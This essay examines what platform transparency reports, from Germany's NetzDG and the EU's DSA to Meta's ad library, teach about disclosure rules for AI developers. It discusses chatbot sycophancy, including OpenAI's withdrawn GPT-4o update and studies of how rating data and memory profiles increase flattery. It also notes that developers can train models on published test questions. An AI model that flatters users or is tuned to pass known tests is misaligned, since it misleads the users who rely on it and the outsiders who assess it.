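# What platform transparency reporting teaches about disclosure rules for AI models

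## How disclosure is meant to produce accountability

A transparency report is a regular public report in which a company gives figures about its own service and describes its practices. Internet and telecommunications companies have published them since 2010, at first mainly to show how often governments asked them to remove content or hand over information about users. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires the largest online platforms to report regularly, assess the risks their services create, undergo independent audits and share data with researchers.

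Some developers of AI models have also begun to publish the instructions their chatbots run on, descriptions of their training data, the guidelines they give to people who rate a model's answers, logs of changes, or reports on safety tests. Several recent laws require some of these disclosures. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers adopt outright the kind of report that platforms publish.

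Both sets of rules are meant to make companies accountable, meaning that outsiders can establish what a company did, demand an explanation, and bring about consequences. Publishing a document achieves this only if people read it, have good reason to believe it, and have some power over the company.

### From publication to changed conduct

Much of what researchers know about when disclosure works comes from older American rules, such as those on food labels and factory emissions. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight of them. Each requires organizations to publish facts about their products or practices, in a standard format and at regular intervals, to reduce a particular harm. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call this "targeted transparency" and distinguish it from open-government policies that release data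 as an end in itself.

Fung and colleagues model disclosure as a loop, the "action cycle". A rule makes an organization disclose new information. Users such as customers, neighbors or investors notice it, weigh it and act differently, and the organization notices the change and responds. They also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If a shopper reads a nutrition label and picks cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has had an effect because it changed her behavior. But it has done little about heart disease, a main reason Congress required the label.

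For companies that report on themselves, it helps to cut the cycle a little differently:

1. The company discloses the right thing, meaning facts that bear on the problem.
2. The facts are accurate.
3. Someone outside the company can use them.
4. That person can impose a consequence or set one off.
5. The company changes its conduct, and not only its disclosure.

Fung and colleagues mostly assume that disclosures are accurate. Accuracy is a separate step here because a platform or an AI developer is often the only party that has the facts.

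The American cases include a failure at each of these points. Factories had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, but weight is a poor measure of danger, so headlines about the "worst polluters" pushed managers to reduce weight and not necessarily risk. Some companies lowered their reported totals by changing only their estimating methods or definitions, without reducing pollution. One analysis of safety sheets for workplace chemicals found that only 51 percent were even partially accurate in every section. Workers could understand only about 60 percent of the information, and those who did understand it often had little choice about where else to work.

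Disclosure worked much better in mortgage lending. Since 1975, American banks have had to disclose data on their home loans, which now includes borrowers' race, gender, income and neighborhood. Few borrowers consult these figures, but advocacy groups used them to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators considered them when a bank asked permission to merge. The data therefore reached experts who could put pressure on the banks. *To Create Transparency Regulation for Digital Platforms, Look to Lessons from Other Sectors* (Ferguson, Mehta and Raman, 2025) makes a similar point about European airline rules, arguing that they work because compensation makes violations expensive. It warns that platforms may absorb smaller penalties as an operating expense.

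Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight disclosure systems they studied as highly effective, three as moderately effective and two as ineffective. These ratings probably overstate how well disclosure usually works, since the researchers chose systems that were mature, well studied and backed by strong mandates. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) widened the analysis to eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

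The evidence for restaurant hygiene grading, a leading example of successful disclosure, has weakened. Los Angeles County began making restaurants post grades in their windows in 1998, and a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. The original method also detected the same apparent effect in neighboring counties that had never changed their grading. Jin and Leslie disputed this, and Handan-Nader and Ho (2019)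 replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader did not question the 2003 study's two other findings, that inspection scores rose and that diners' choices shifted. Disclosure may well have changed behavior in Los Angeles, but the evidence that it made anyone healthier is weak.

### Seeing a system and governing it

The American research is about readers who are too busy, confused or powerless to act. Ananny and Crawford raised a more basic doubt in *Seeing without knowing* (2016), arguing that people tend to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works, and knowing how it works with being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and judged it inadequate for governing algorithmic systems in particular.

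Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that a company could hand over all its documentation, procedures and code and still achieve no transparency if the relevant audience cannot follow the material. Reading the code may not help much anyway, because a model can learn a discriminatory pattern that appears nowhere in the program. Kemper and Kolkman think accountability needs a "critical audience", people with the interest and skill to question a system. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and draws attention away from the politics at stake.

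These are arguments more than measurements, and the mortgage case does not fit either side neatly. Advocates worked from a bank's lending results without seeing how it judged applicants. That supports the critics' view that seeing inside a system is not the same as controlling it, but it also suggests that outsiders can sometimes govern a system they cannot see into, provided they have data on its outcomes and a regulator who listens.

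A more modest response starts with the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what decision each disclosure should inform, and point out that benchmark scores may help a researcher but mean little to an investor. (Both have ties to Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations they discuss.) They add that some readers care about the AI model, some about the system built around it, and some about the corporation. The difference between model and system matters a great deal to anyone trying to explain a chatbot's behavior.

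### What determines a chatbot's behavior

A chatbot is a model with a lot of software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Four layers shape the reply that a user reads.

During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model over weeks or months to adjust its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Next, people or other models rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers can repeat this feedback stage without redoing the pretraining. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary text, that a company places before each user's conversation. An employee can rewrite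 it without retraining the model. The serving software is everything else between the model and the user, such as content filters, web search, the routing that picks which model answers, and any memory feature that supplies notes about the user.

Suppose a chatbot begins to flatter people. It calls a weak business plan brilliant and endorses grievances that it would have questioned the day before. Users can't tell whether the company switched to a model with newer pretraining data, changed what the raters reward, added a line to the system prompt asking for more warmth, or turned on a memory feature without changing the model or the prompt.

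Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured some of these routes in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They first examined three public collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. The team then trained a small model with an automated judge. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; values drawn at random sometimes raised wrongful agreement and sometimes lowered it. Finally, they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across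 14 models, with no retraining.

The set-ups differ too much to use these numbers to rank the causes of any one incident, and models react differently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models but reports no increase in Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Still, the profile result means a chatbot can start flattering people without any change to its weights.

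OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update to its GPT-4o model that the company released and then withdrew in April 2025. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, and it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

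An outsider who saved the chatbot's answers that week could have seen its behavior shift more than once because of changes to different layers of the system. A complete public archive of system prompts would have recorded the Sunday patch, which was part of the fix, but not the change that caused the problem. OpenAI conceded that its release notes had not contained enough information about the changes.

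The main disclosures that companies make, or that others want from them, each cover only part of this ground.

| Disclosure | Layer it covers | Use in the flattery case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System prompt | Reveals a new instruction; no help if the company retrained the model |
| Training data summary | Pretraining, sometimes feedback data | May reveal a new source, rarely its effect on behavior |
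| Feedback guidelines | Training on feedback | Reveal whether raters had instructions to favor warmth; may omit signals such as users' clicks |
| Behavior specification (a public statement of how the model should behave) | None directly | Lets outsiders call flattery a breach of the company's own standard |
| Change log | Whichever layer an entry names | Supplies a date, and a cause only if the entry includes one |
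| Safety report | The model or system as tested | Reveals whether the developer tested for flattery |

The table has no row for the serving software. Readers of these documents would learn about a new memory feature or a different routing rule only if a change log happened to mention it.

### Diagnosis and disclosure theater

Diagnosis means tracing an observed model behavior to its cause (training data, feedback training, system prompt or serving software) and, if the behavior changed, to a date. One way to test whether a disclosure allows this is to imagine giving it to a competent outsider who can use the chatbot but has not heard the company's explanation. The disclosure passes if she could identify the cause and the date, and say what evidence would prove her wrong. It partly passes if it only lets her rule out a cause. For example, if a chatbot began flattering users on a Tuesday, a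 complete and genuine history of its system prompts with no edit that day would not tell her why, but it would rule out a prompt edit.

The standard is high. OpenAI had every record it needed, but a week after the launch it still wrote only that changes "may have played a part".

Disclosure theater is disclosure that meets a rule or improves a company's reputation but gives outsiders nothing they can check or act on. Two tests for it are whether anyone outside the company could show the statement to be false, and whether any reader would act differently after learning it. A release note consisting only of "we improved the model's personality" fails both tests, because it is too vague to disprove or plan around. A note that the company added thumbs-up clicks as a training reward on April 24 is hard to verify from outside, but a researcher could act on it by comparing answers saved before and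 after that date.

A careful, truthful document can still be theater, because it can fail both questions. A false statement that outsiders can catch is instead a failure of accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between transparency that is "performative and unverifiable" and the "substantive and rigorous" kind. Disclosure can also become theater over time. Weil and colleagues found that some disclosure policies grow stronger with age while others become costly and irrelevant, particularly where companies learn to game them or markets change.

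### How far the comparison with platforms goes

Platforms and AI developers share traits that make disclosure hard. Both run private systems and hold the only records of them. Platforms have largely chosen what to count and how, and Bommasani and colleagues note that they rarely give third parties enough access to validate the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the public knows little about how most advanced AI models are developed, and least about those that companies use only internally. Both platforms and AI models also change too quickly for annual reports to keep up. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

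Anyone can question an AI model, which is the big difference from a platform. A platform assembles a separate feed for each user, and nobody outside the company can see all of them, so a researcher who wants to know how widely a post spread has to rely on the company's data. A researcher who suspects a chatbot of flattery can send it the same weak business plan a thousand times and count how often it praises the plan. This is called black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the weights or the training data. Some developers also release the weights for anyone to download, and platforms have no close equivalent.

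Black-box access also has gaps. A tester sees the version the company serves to her account, with her settings and memory profile, which may differ from the version other people get. OpenAI, for example, tried its flattering update on a small number of users before the general launch. She also cannot question a model the company has withdrawn, so the evidence is gone unless somebody saved its answers at the time. Finally, her thousand test questions cannot show what happened in real people's conversations. Only the company's logs can show how many users the chatbot flattered and what they went on to do, so outsiders depend on the company for this information as much as they do for information about a platform's feed.

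## Platform transparency reports

Google published the first of these reports in 2010. It counted more than 1,200 requests from governments in 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information, and listed where its services were blocked. Bommasani and colleagues trace the practice to public anger over surveillance and over the release of dissidents' information to the Chinese government. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon followed, and many more companies joined after Edward Snowden disclosed the US National Security Agency's surveillance practices in 2013. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 6 companies with such reports in 2012 and more than 60 in 2015.

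Figures on government requests did little to embarrass the companies. That began to change in 2015, when the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report how it enforced its own rules against users. Outside groups pushed companies to disclose more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation scored companies on privacy and free speech, and WordPress and Apple advertised their high marks. Twitter reworked its reports after two research groups published a toolkit for writing them.

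By 2021, 88 technology companies had published a transparency report. Bommasani and colleagues find that new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has fallen steeply since then. They cite X, formerly Twitter, which had stopped updating its transparency pages by early 2024. X published a new report that September, but the gap shows how much a voluntary practice depends on who owns the company.

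### What the usual figures measure

A typical report has four parts. Two cover government requests for user information and legal demands from governments to remove content, usually with the number of requests per country and the share the company complied with. A third covers copyright and trademark claims. The last covers enforcement of the company's own policies, such as its harassment rules, and this is where a reader would look for evidence that a platform is safe.

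The main figure in a platform transparency report is the number of posts or accounts the company acted on. Some companies add a "proactive rate", the share of those posts that the company found before any user reported them. Neither figure includes harmful posts that nobody caught, so a platform could have a proactive rate of 95 percent and still miss most of its harmful material. Companies also count differently. If a thousand people upload the same video, one company might count one removal and another a thousand.

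Readers can learn little from a removal count. Suppose, for example, that every harmful post the company leaves up gets 100 views, and that the posts it removes come down before anyone sees them.

| Invented platform | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts uploaded | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful posts removed | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmful posts left up | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Views of harmful posts | 400,000 | 1,100,000 |
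| Views of all posts | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share of views that were of harmful posts | 0.04% | 0.11% |

If the company publishes only the second row, readers learn that removals rose by half, which looks like progress, but not that the number of harmful posts left up almost tripled. They also can't rule out that harmful uploads stayed at 10,000 and the company got better at finding them, because removals would still have risen from 6,000 to 9,000, with only 1,000 harmful posts left up.

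The bottom row is called prevalence, and a company can estimate it by drawing views at random and asking reviewers to judge the post behind each one. With 100,000 views drawn each quarter, reviewers would expect to find about 40 harmful ones in the first sample and 110 in the second. Chance would rarely move those counts by more than about 12 and 21 respectively, so the company could be confident that the rise was real. Unlike removals, which measure how much the company did, prevalence measures how often people came across harmful posts, including the ones the company missed.

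Prevalence can mislead too, because it is a ratio. If a harmless trend had tripled total views to 3 billion in the second quarter, prevalence would have dipped to about 0.037 percent even though harmful posts got 700,000 more views than before.

Facebook publishes estimates of the prevalence of hate speech on its platform. *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (Peukert, 2022) cites the company's claim that this prevalence fell by about half between mid-2020 and mid-2021, to 0.05 percent. Such an estimate is more useful than a removal count. But it rests on Facebook's own definition of hate speech, outsiders cannot redraw the sample, and a global average could hide a much worse month in one country or language.

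### The report Facebook held back

Companies that report voluntarily also choose when to publish. In 2021 journalists used CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook owned, to list the posts with the most likes, comments and shares, and right-wing commentators often topped the lists. Facebook objected that these lists measured reactions rather than how many people had seen a post. On August 18 it published a report on the content viewed by the most users in the United States in the second quarter, and much of that content was innocuous.

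Two days later *The New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier report, covering the first quarter, and shelved it because executives worried about how it would look. The most viewed link in that quarter was a news article about a Florida doctor who died after a Covid-19 vaccination, which nearly 54 million accounts had seen. (A medical examiner later found too little evidence to say whether the vaccine had contributed.) Facebook released the report the next day. A spokesman said the company had expected it to attract attention and wanted to make some fixes first.

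The second-quarter report could be accurate in every line and still mislead readers by leaving a flattering impression. Readers couldn't tell from it that an earlier report existed, and they learned of that report only through a leak. A fixed publication schedule would have helped, since outsiders would at least have noticed that a report was missing.

### Germany's complaint counts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, set a schedule for transparency reports and listed what they had to contain. It took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million users in the country. These networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. The act relied on 22 existing offenses, such as defamation and incitement, and created no new speech crimes.

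Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to report every six months on the complaints, its removals, its response times and the staff who did the work. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that lawmakers wanted the reports to inform the public and provide evidence for judging the law.

The three largest networks reported these totals for the first year:

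| Network | January to June 2018 | July to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 complaints | 256,462 complaints |
| YouTube | 214,827 complaints | 250,957 complaints |
| Facebook | 886 complaints about 1,704 posts | 500 complaints about 1,048 posts |

Facebook had the most users of the three, but its count was tiny because of where it had put the complaint form. On YouTube and Twitter, users flagging a post could tick a box to make the flag a NetzDG complaint. On Facebook, the button next to a post offered only the company's own categories, such as nudity or hate speech. The NetzDG form was behind a link in the help pages and beside the site's legal notice, and it warned users that false statements could be punishable. Most people who reported a criminal post therefore used the ordinary button, and Facebook left those reports out of its NetzDG count.

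The form distorted other figures as well. *Social networks publish their second transparency reports* (Raab, 2019) notes that Facebook reported better-quality complaints because the share that led to removal had risen from 21 to 35 percent. YouTube removed about 22 percent of the videos reported to it. Comparing these percentages can't show whether Facebook was stricter or its users complained more carefully, because people determined enough to find Facebook's form were probably not typical of its users.

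In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the act, fined Facebook 2 million euros over its report for the first half of 2018. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019), the office found the form "too hidden" and the report incomplete, since it listed only a fraction of users' complaints about unlawful content. German news outlets had already pointed out the gap between Facebook and its rivals. The office had a second clue, according to Drabiniok's *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (2019), because the figures were inconsistent with a separate report on how Facebook enforced its own standards. The office could therefore argue, without first obtaining Facebook's internal records, that the count was incomplete.

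Facebook replied that its reports complied with the act but that "the law lacks clarity", as quoted in DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). The defense had some merit, because the act did not require networks to build the form into their existing buttons and, as the regulator conceded, did not expressly forbid two parallel channels. But it did require a complaint procedure that was "easily recognisable" and "directly accessible", and a link beside the legal notice is hard to describe that way. Germany's justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, accused the company of skewing the extent of the problem by counting selectively.

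The fine had little visible effect. Facebook's count rose to 4,274 in the second half of 2019, still far below the six-figure totals of its rivals. Peukert found the case still pending in October 2021. He also notes that, of the 1,462 proceedings the office had opened under the act by June 2020, only this one ended in a fine. A draft amendment before the German parliament acknowledged in 2020 that the office had no power to order companies to fix defects, so it could punish a company for a bad report but couldn't require a better form.

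### What the German reports were good for

Heldt concluded that the reports could not serve as a basis for revising the law or writing similar ones. The networks had set up their complaint forms so differently that their totals were not comparable. All three also checked a reported post against their own rules first and turned to German law only if the post passed. The reports did not show how many of the posts removed under the companies' own hate speech rules were also illegal in Germany, so a reader could not separate the effect of the act from what the companies would have done anyway. Heldt did credit the act with larger, more specialized review teams and faster responses.

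The Bundesregierung (2020), Germany's federal government, was more positive in its official evaluation. It found that the reports gave the first detailed view of how many complaints the networks received and how quickly they responded, which the public had no way to know before the act. Nearly all companies also supplied more information over time. On average, the networks removed only about 20 percent of reported posts, which the government cited as evidence against the common fear that they would delete almost anything users complained about to avoid fines. This is decent evidence, but the government admitted that the data could not show whether the networks removed the right posts.

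It also admitted that some of the contents could not be checked. For example, companies had to describe how they informed the people involved about a decision, but the Federal Office of Justice could establish only that a company had written something under that heading, not whether it was true. Networks also counted complaints differently. Some counted each submission, and others counted each post that a submission named, so the number of complaints in Facebook's second report can be either 500 or 1,048.

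An older, simpler test had produced clearer results. In 2016 and 2017 jugendschutz.net, a German youth protection organization, reported illegal posts to the platforms as an ordinary user and counted how many were removed. In the second round, YouTube removed 90 percent, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. When the organization reported the same material under its own name, the platforms removed nearly all of it. The test covered only posts the testers chose, so it could not show how much illegal material was on each platform. But the testers knew which posts they had reported and could see which were removed, so they did not have to rely on the companies' counts. This was the platform equivalent of black-box testing. Lawmakers cited the results when they proposed the act.

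Omissions are also easier to spot when rules specify what a report must contain. From late 2021 the networks had to let users appeal moderation decisions and publish figures on those appeals. HateAid, a German organization that supports people who face abuse online, compared the reports and could not find these figures in Twitter's, although the other networks had included them.

### Standard templates in the European Union

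The DSA has since replaced most of NetzDG and extended mandatory reporting across the European Union. In the first round, 19 platforms reported on their removals, their error rates, the median time they took to act and the staff they assigned to each language. Bommasani and colleagues single out X's disclosure that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of seven other languages, including Polish, Dutch and Italian.

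No outsider could have worked out those numbers by using the site. A regulator or a Polish journalist can use them to see exactly where to look, and former employees could contradict them if they were false. They are useful partly because X had little room to define them in its own favor. They don't prove that moderation in Polish was bad, since X may have relied on software or on people who spoke Polish as a second language.

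Early DSA reports still varied in layout, categories and the periods they covered. In November 2024 the European Commission adopted templates that require companies to report their figures in standard machine-readable tables, with the same categories of illegal content and the same reporting periods. The categories match those in the DSA's public database of moderation decisions. Companies had to start collecting data this way in July 2025, and the first reports on the new template were due in early 2026. Researchers can now compare the same figure across platforms instead of searching dozens of documents for a rough equivalent.

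The required breakdown also addresses part of what went wrong in Germany. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, gives the number of notices it received in its report for the second half of 2025, and separates those that led to action under its own guidelines from those where the content was illegal. But a common table still leaves out complaints that users give up on filing. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it hard for users to report illegal content, through unnecessary steps and confusing design. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, then six years after the fine, the notice counts in Meta's tables have much the same defect as Facebook's German count.

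### Compelled reports and free speech in the United States

Unlike the European Union, American states are bound by the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including mandatory reports. *X Corp. v. Bonta* tested how far that limit protects platforms.

The case, which X brought in 2023, concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year. The companies had to disclose whether and how their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give figures on the posts they flagged and acted on in those categories. A violation could cost up to $15,000 a day.

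California argued that it was asking for facts about policies the companies already had. The law did not require them to moderate anything, and a company with no definition of hate speech could say so. The state also said users needed the information to choose between platforms. A federal district court agreed in December 2023, applying the lenient test that American courts use when a rule makes businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services.

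X argued that deciding what counts as hate speech or misinformation is a contested political judgment, and that the reports were really meant to press companies into removing lawful speech that the state disliked. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely accepted the first point. It held that the law was subject to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because it made companies express views on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen. The court thought the provisions would probably fail that test because the state had narrower ways to inform consumers. For example, a company might disclose that it moderates a category of speech without having to define the category, or release a sample of the posts it had removed.

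In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions, but the duty to publish terms of service remained in force. The wider law remains unsettled. In 2022 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld a Texas requirement for twice-yearly moderation reports, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2024 in a decision focused on other parts of the Texas law. New York then adopted an act closely modeled on California's, and X sued over it too in June 2025.

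Figures on hate speech mean little unless the term is defined, and choosing a definition involves a political judgment. But the ruling makes it harder to get comparable reports, because companies need to use the same categories and the court objected to the state imposing them. Rules that require dates, staff numbers or counts of government requests would probably be safer in court, since a company can provide these without taking a position on what counts as extremism.

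### Six principles for AI developers

Bommasani and colleagues drew six design principles from the platforms' record for the reports they wanted AI developers to publish. The better platform reports already follow three of them. They gather the information in one place (centralization), they arrange it under predictable headings (structure), and they explain what readers need to know to interpret it (contextualization). Platforms have mostly failed at the other three:

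- **Independent specification:** someone other than the company decides what the report must contain, so that the company can't include only what makes it look good.
- **Standardization:** every company reports the same indicators in the same form.
- **Methodologies:** each company explains how it calculated its figures.

For AI, they proposed a uniform set of indicators taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, their scorecard of developers' openness.

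Most of these principles would not have fixed the NetzDG reports. The reports appeared in the official gazette under headings set by law, and parliament, not Facebook, had decided that they must include the number of complaints. A stated methodology would have helped readers see why Facebook's number, 1,048, was so low, but Facebook could still have published the same number. Heldt worked out the reason partly by exploring the complaint forms.

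Standardization could have prevented the failure if it had covered how companies collect a figure as well as how they present it. Germany would have had to define a complaint as any user report about a potentially criminal post, whichever button the user pressed, and specify whether one submission about three posts counted once or three times. The Federal Office of Justice adopted roughly that definition, but only when it imposed the fine, a year after the first reports came out.

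If an AI developer had to publish the number of complaints it received about dangerous answers, it could keep the total similarly low by accepting complaints only through a form that few users find. A precise definition of a complaint would prevent this, but the developer could still count dishonestly, and none of the six principles requires an outsider to check.

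## Public libraries of ads and moderation decisions

When a company publishes only a total, readers have to trust its counting. If it also publishes the records behind the total, they can search them, recount them and compare them with other sources. For example, if Facebook had listed its German complaints one by one, readers could have seen how it got from 500 complaints to 1,048 posts.

Platforms publish such records mainly in ad libraries, which are searchable collections of the ads on a platform, and in the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission runs the database, which holds a short record of each decision by a platform to remove or restrict something a user posted. The DSA requires both, and the Commission fined X partly over its ad library.

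### An audit of Facebook's political ads

Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018, after foreign buyers placed political ads on Facebook during the 2016 American election. Anyone can search it for ads now running on Facebook and Instagram. Meta requires buyers of political ads to prove their identity and declare them as political. The library keeps declared ads for seven years, along with the name of whoever paid and rough figures for spending and views.

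Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, tested how well Facebook caught political ads that advertisers had not declared. From July 2020 to February 2021, they collected ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one known political ad. Each day they copied the ads these pages were running, whether or not Facebook had labeled them political, and they rechecked each ad's label two weeks after first seeing it. The final dataset had 33.8 million ads, 4.2 million of them labeled political.

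To find ads that Facebook had missed, the researchers picked out pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and other political groups. Facebook required these pages to declare every ad, so the researchers did not have to judge each ad themselves. To find ads that Facebook had flagged by mistake, three of them read a random sample of 300 flagged ads from American advertisers.

Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads within two weeks and missed 116,963, 61 percent more than it flagged. Many of the flags were also wrong. In the sample, 55 percent of the flagged ads were not political by Facebook's own definition, 22 percent were, and the researchers could not agree on the other 23 percent. Their estimate that Facebook was right 45 percent of the time counts all the disputed ads as correctly flagged.

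Among clearly political pages, political ads that Facebook missed made up less than 1 percent of all ads in the United States, but between 30 and 45 percent in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The American figure is low mainly because political advertisers there usually declare their ads. Facebook caught only 416 of the 11,356 ads they didn't declare.

These rates leave out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. The company reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the buyers had not completed its identity checks, so its screening before ads ran may have worked much better than its enforcement afterward. But the researchers could not follow political advertisers that had never declared an ad or been caught, and these advertisers may have the most to hide.

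The audit also exposed a flaw in the library. At the time, ads without the political label disappeared from it as soon as they stopped running, so the archive kept no lasting record of the political ads that Facebook had failed to recognize. Le Pochat and colleagues could count these misses only because they had made copies while the ads were live.

### Japan's keyword test

In 2024 scam ads flooded Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Some promoted fraudulent investments, and others used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that the government would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

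Reuters obtained internal Meta documents about what happened next and described them in a December 2025 article, which Carrier Management republished. Meta realized that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.

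Within a few months, the searches returned almost no scam ads. One memo recorded fewer than 100 in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator from the ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff noted the praise. Japan did not require advertiser verification. The documents can't prove that the search results were the reason, but Meta considered the method successful enough to add it to a "general global playbook" for the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and other markets.

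For these markets, Meta built a list of keywords for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked, and it ran any ad that turned up in a new search through its enforcement systems again. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because regulators might object. In the rest of the playbook, Meta planned to delay regulation by offering voluntary verification a year before an expected law, making it compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers after six months, and asking for extensions if the law passed anyway.

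Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and said user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that the deletions were real, and they probably kept some people in Japan from losing money. But according to Meta's own documents, another purpose was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". An ad that many people saw but no regulator was likely to search for would have been a lower priority.

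Police figures don't clearly show how much the effort helped. According to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り* (2026), a Japanese news report, police recorded 9,523 cases of investment fraud on social media in 2025, up 48.5 percent. They recorded only 352 in January 2025 and 334 in February, compared with an implied average of about 530 a month in 2024, so the legislator may have seen a real improvement. The count then rose to 1,326 in December and fell to 483 in September 2026. These figures cover every platform, and many of the scams began with a private message or an ordinary post instead of an ad.

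Japan still relies on requests to platforms. In August 2026 seven ministries and agencies asked five large platform companies to verify advertisers. The communications ministry had earlier asked the same companies how many scam ads people had asked them to remove and how many they had removed. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo Japan, gave adequate figures, but Google, Meta, TikTok and X did not.

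### When a company knows the test

A keyword search is a reasonable test of a platform's ads as long as the ads it finds are typical of the rest. Once the company knows the keywords, it can clean up the ads they find and leave the others, after which the search no longer shows what the platform's ads are like overall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target.

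Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million ads are scams, and the company deletes the 1,000 that the regulator finds by keyword search.

| Invented platform | Before the clean-up | After |
|---|---|---|
| All ads | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| Scam ads | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Scam ads found by the regulator's keywords | 1,000 | 0 |
| Scam ads expected in a random sample of 10,000 ads | 100 | 90 |

The regulator's searches would suggest that the company had solved the problem, when nine in ten scam ads were still running. A random sample would show a drop from about 100 scam ads to about 90, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the regulator would rightly conclude that little had changed. The company can lower the number in the last row only by removing scams across the whole platform. Sampling views instead of ads would be better still, because one scam ad may reach millions of people and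 another almost nobody.

Random sampling needs a complete list of ads, which a search box does not provide. Regulators could instead keep their keywords secret or change them each time, but this is hard when the company runs the search engine. Meta could see what people typed, and because it rechecked every ad that a new search returned, even a keyword it had never seen before could lead it to clean up the results.

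It is safer to copy the records first and then choose which to examine, as Le Pochat and colleagues did when they drew their 300 ads. Their copy would keep an ad even if Facebook deleted it the next day. But it would still miss any ads that users see and the library omits. Volunteers can check for such omissions by recording the ads in their own feeds and looking them up in the library.

Outsiders who test AI models face a similar problem. If they publish their test questions, a developer can train its model to answer those questions well without improving its other answers. Keeping the questions private only partly helps, because anyone who tests a chatbot on the developer's servers sends the developer the questions.

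### Taiwan's verification rule

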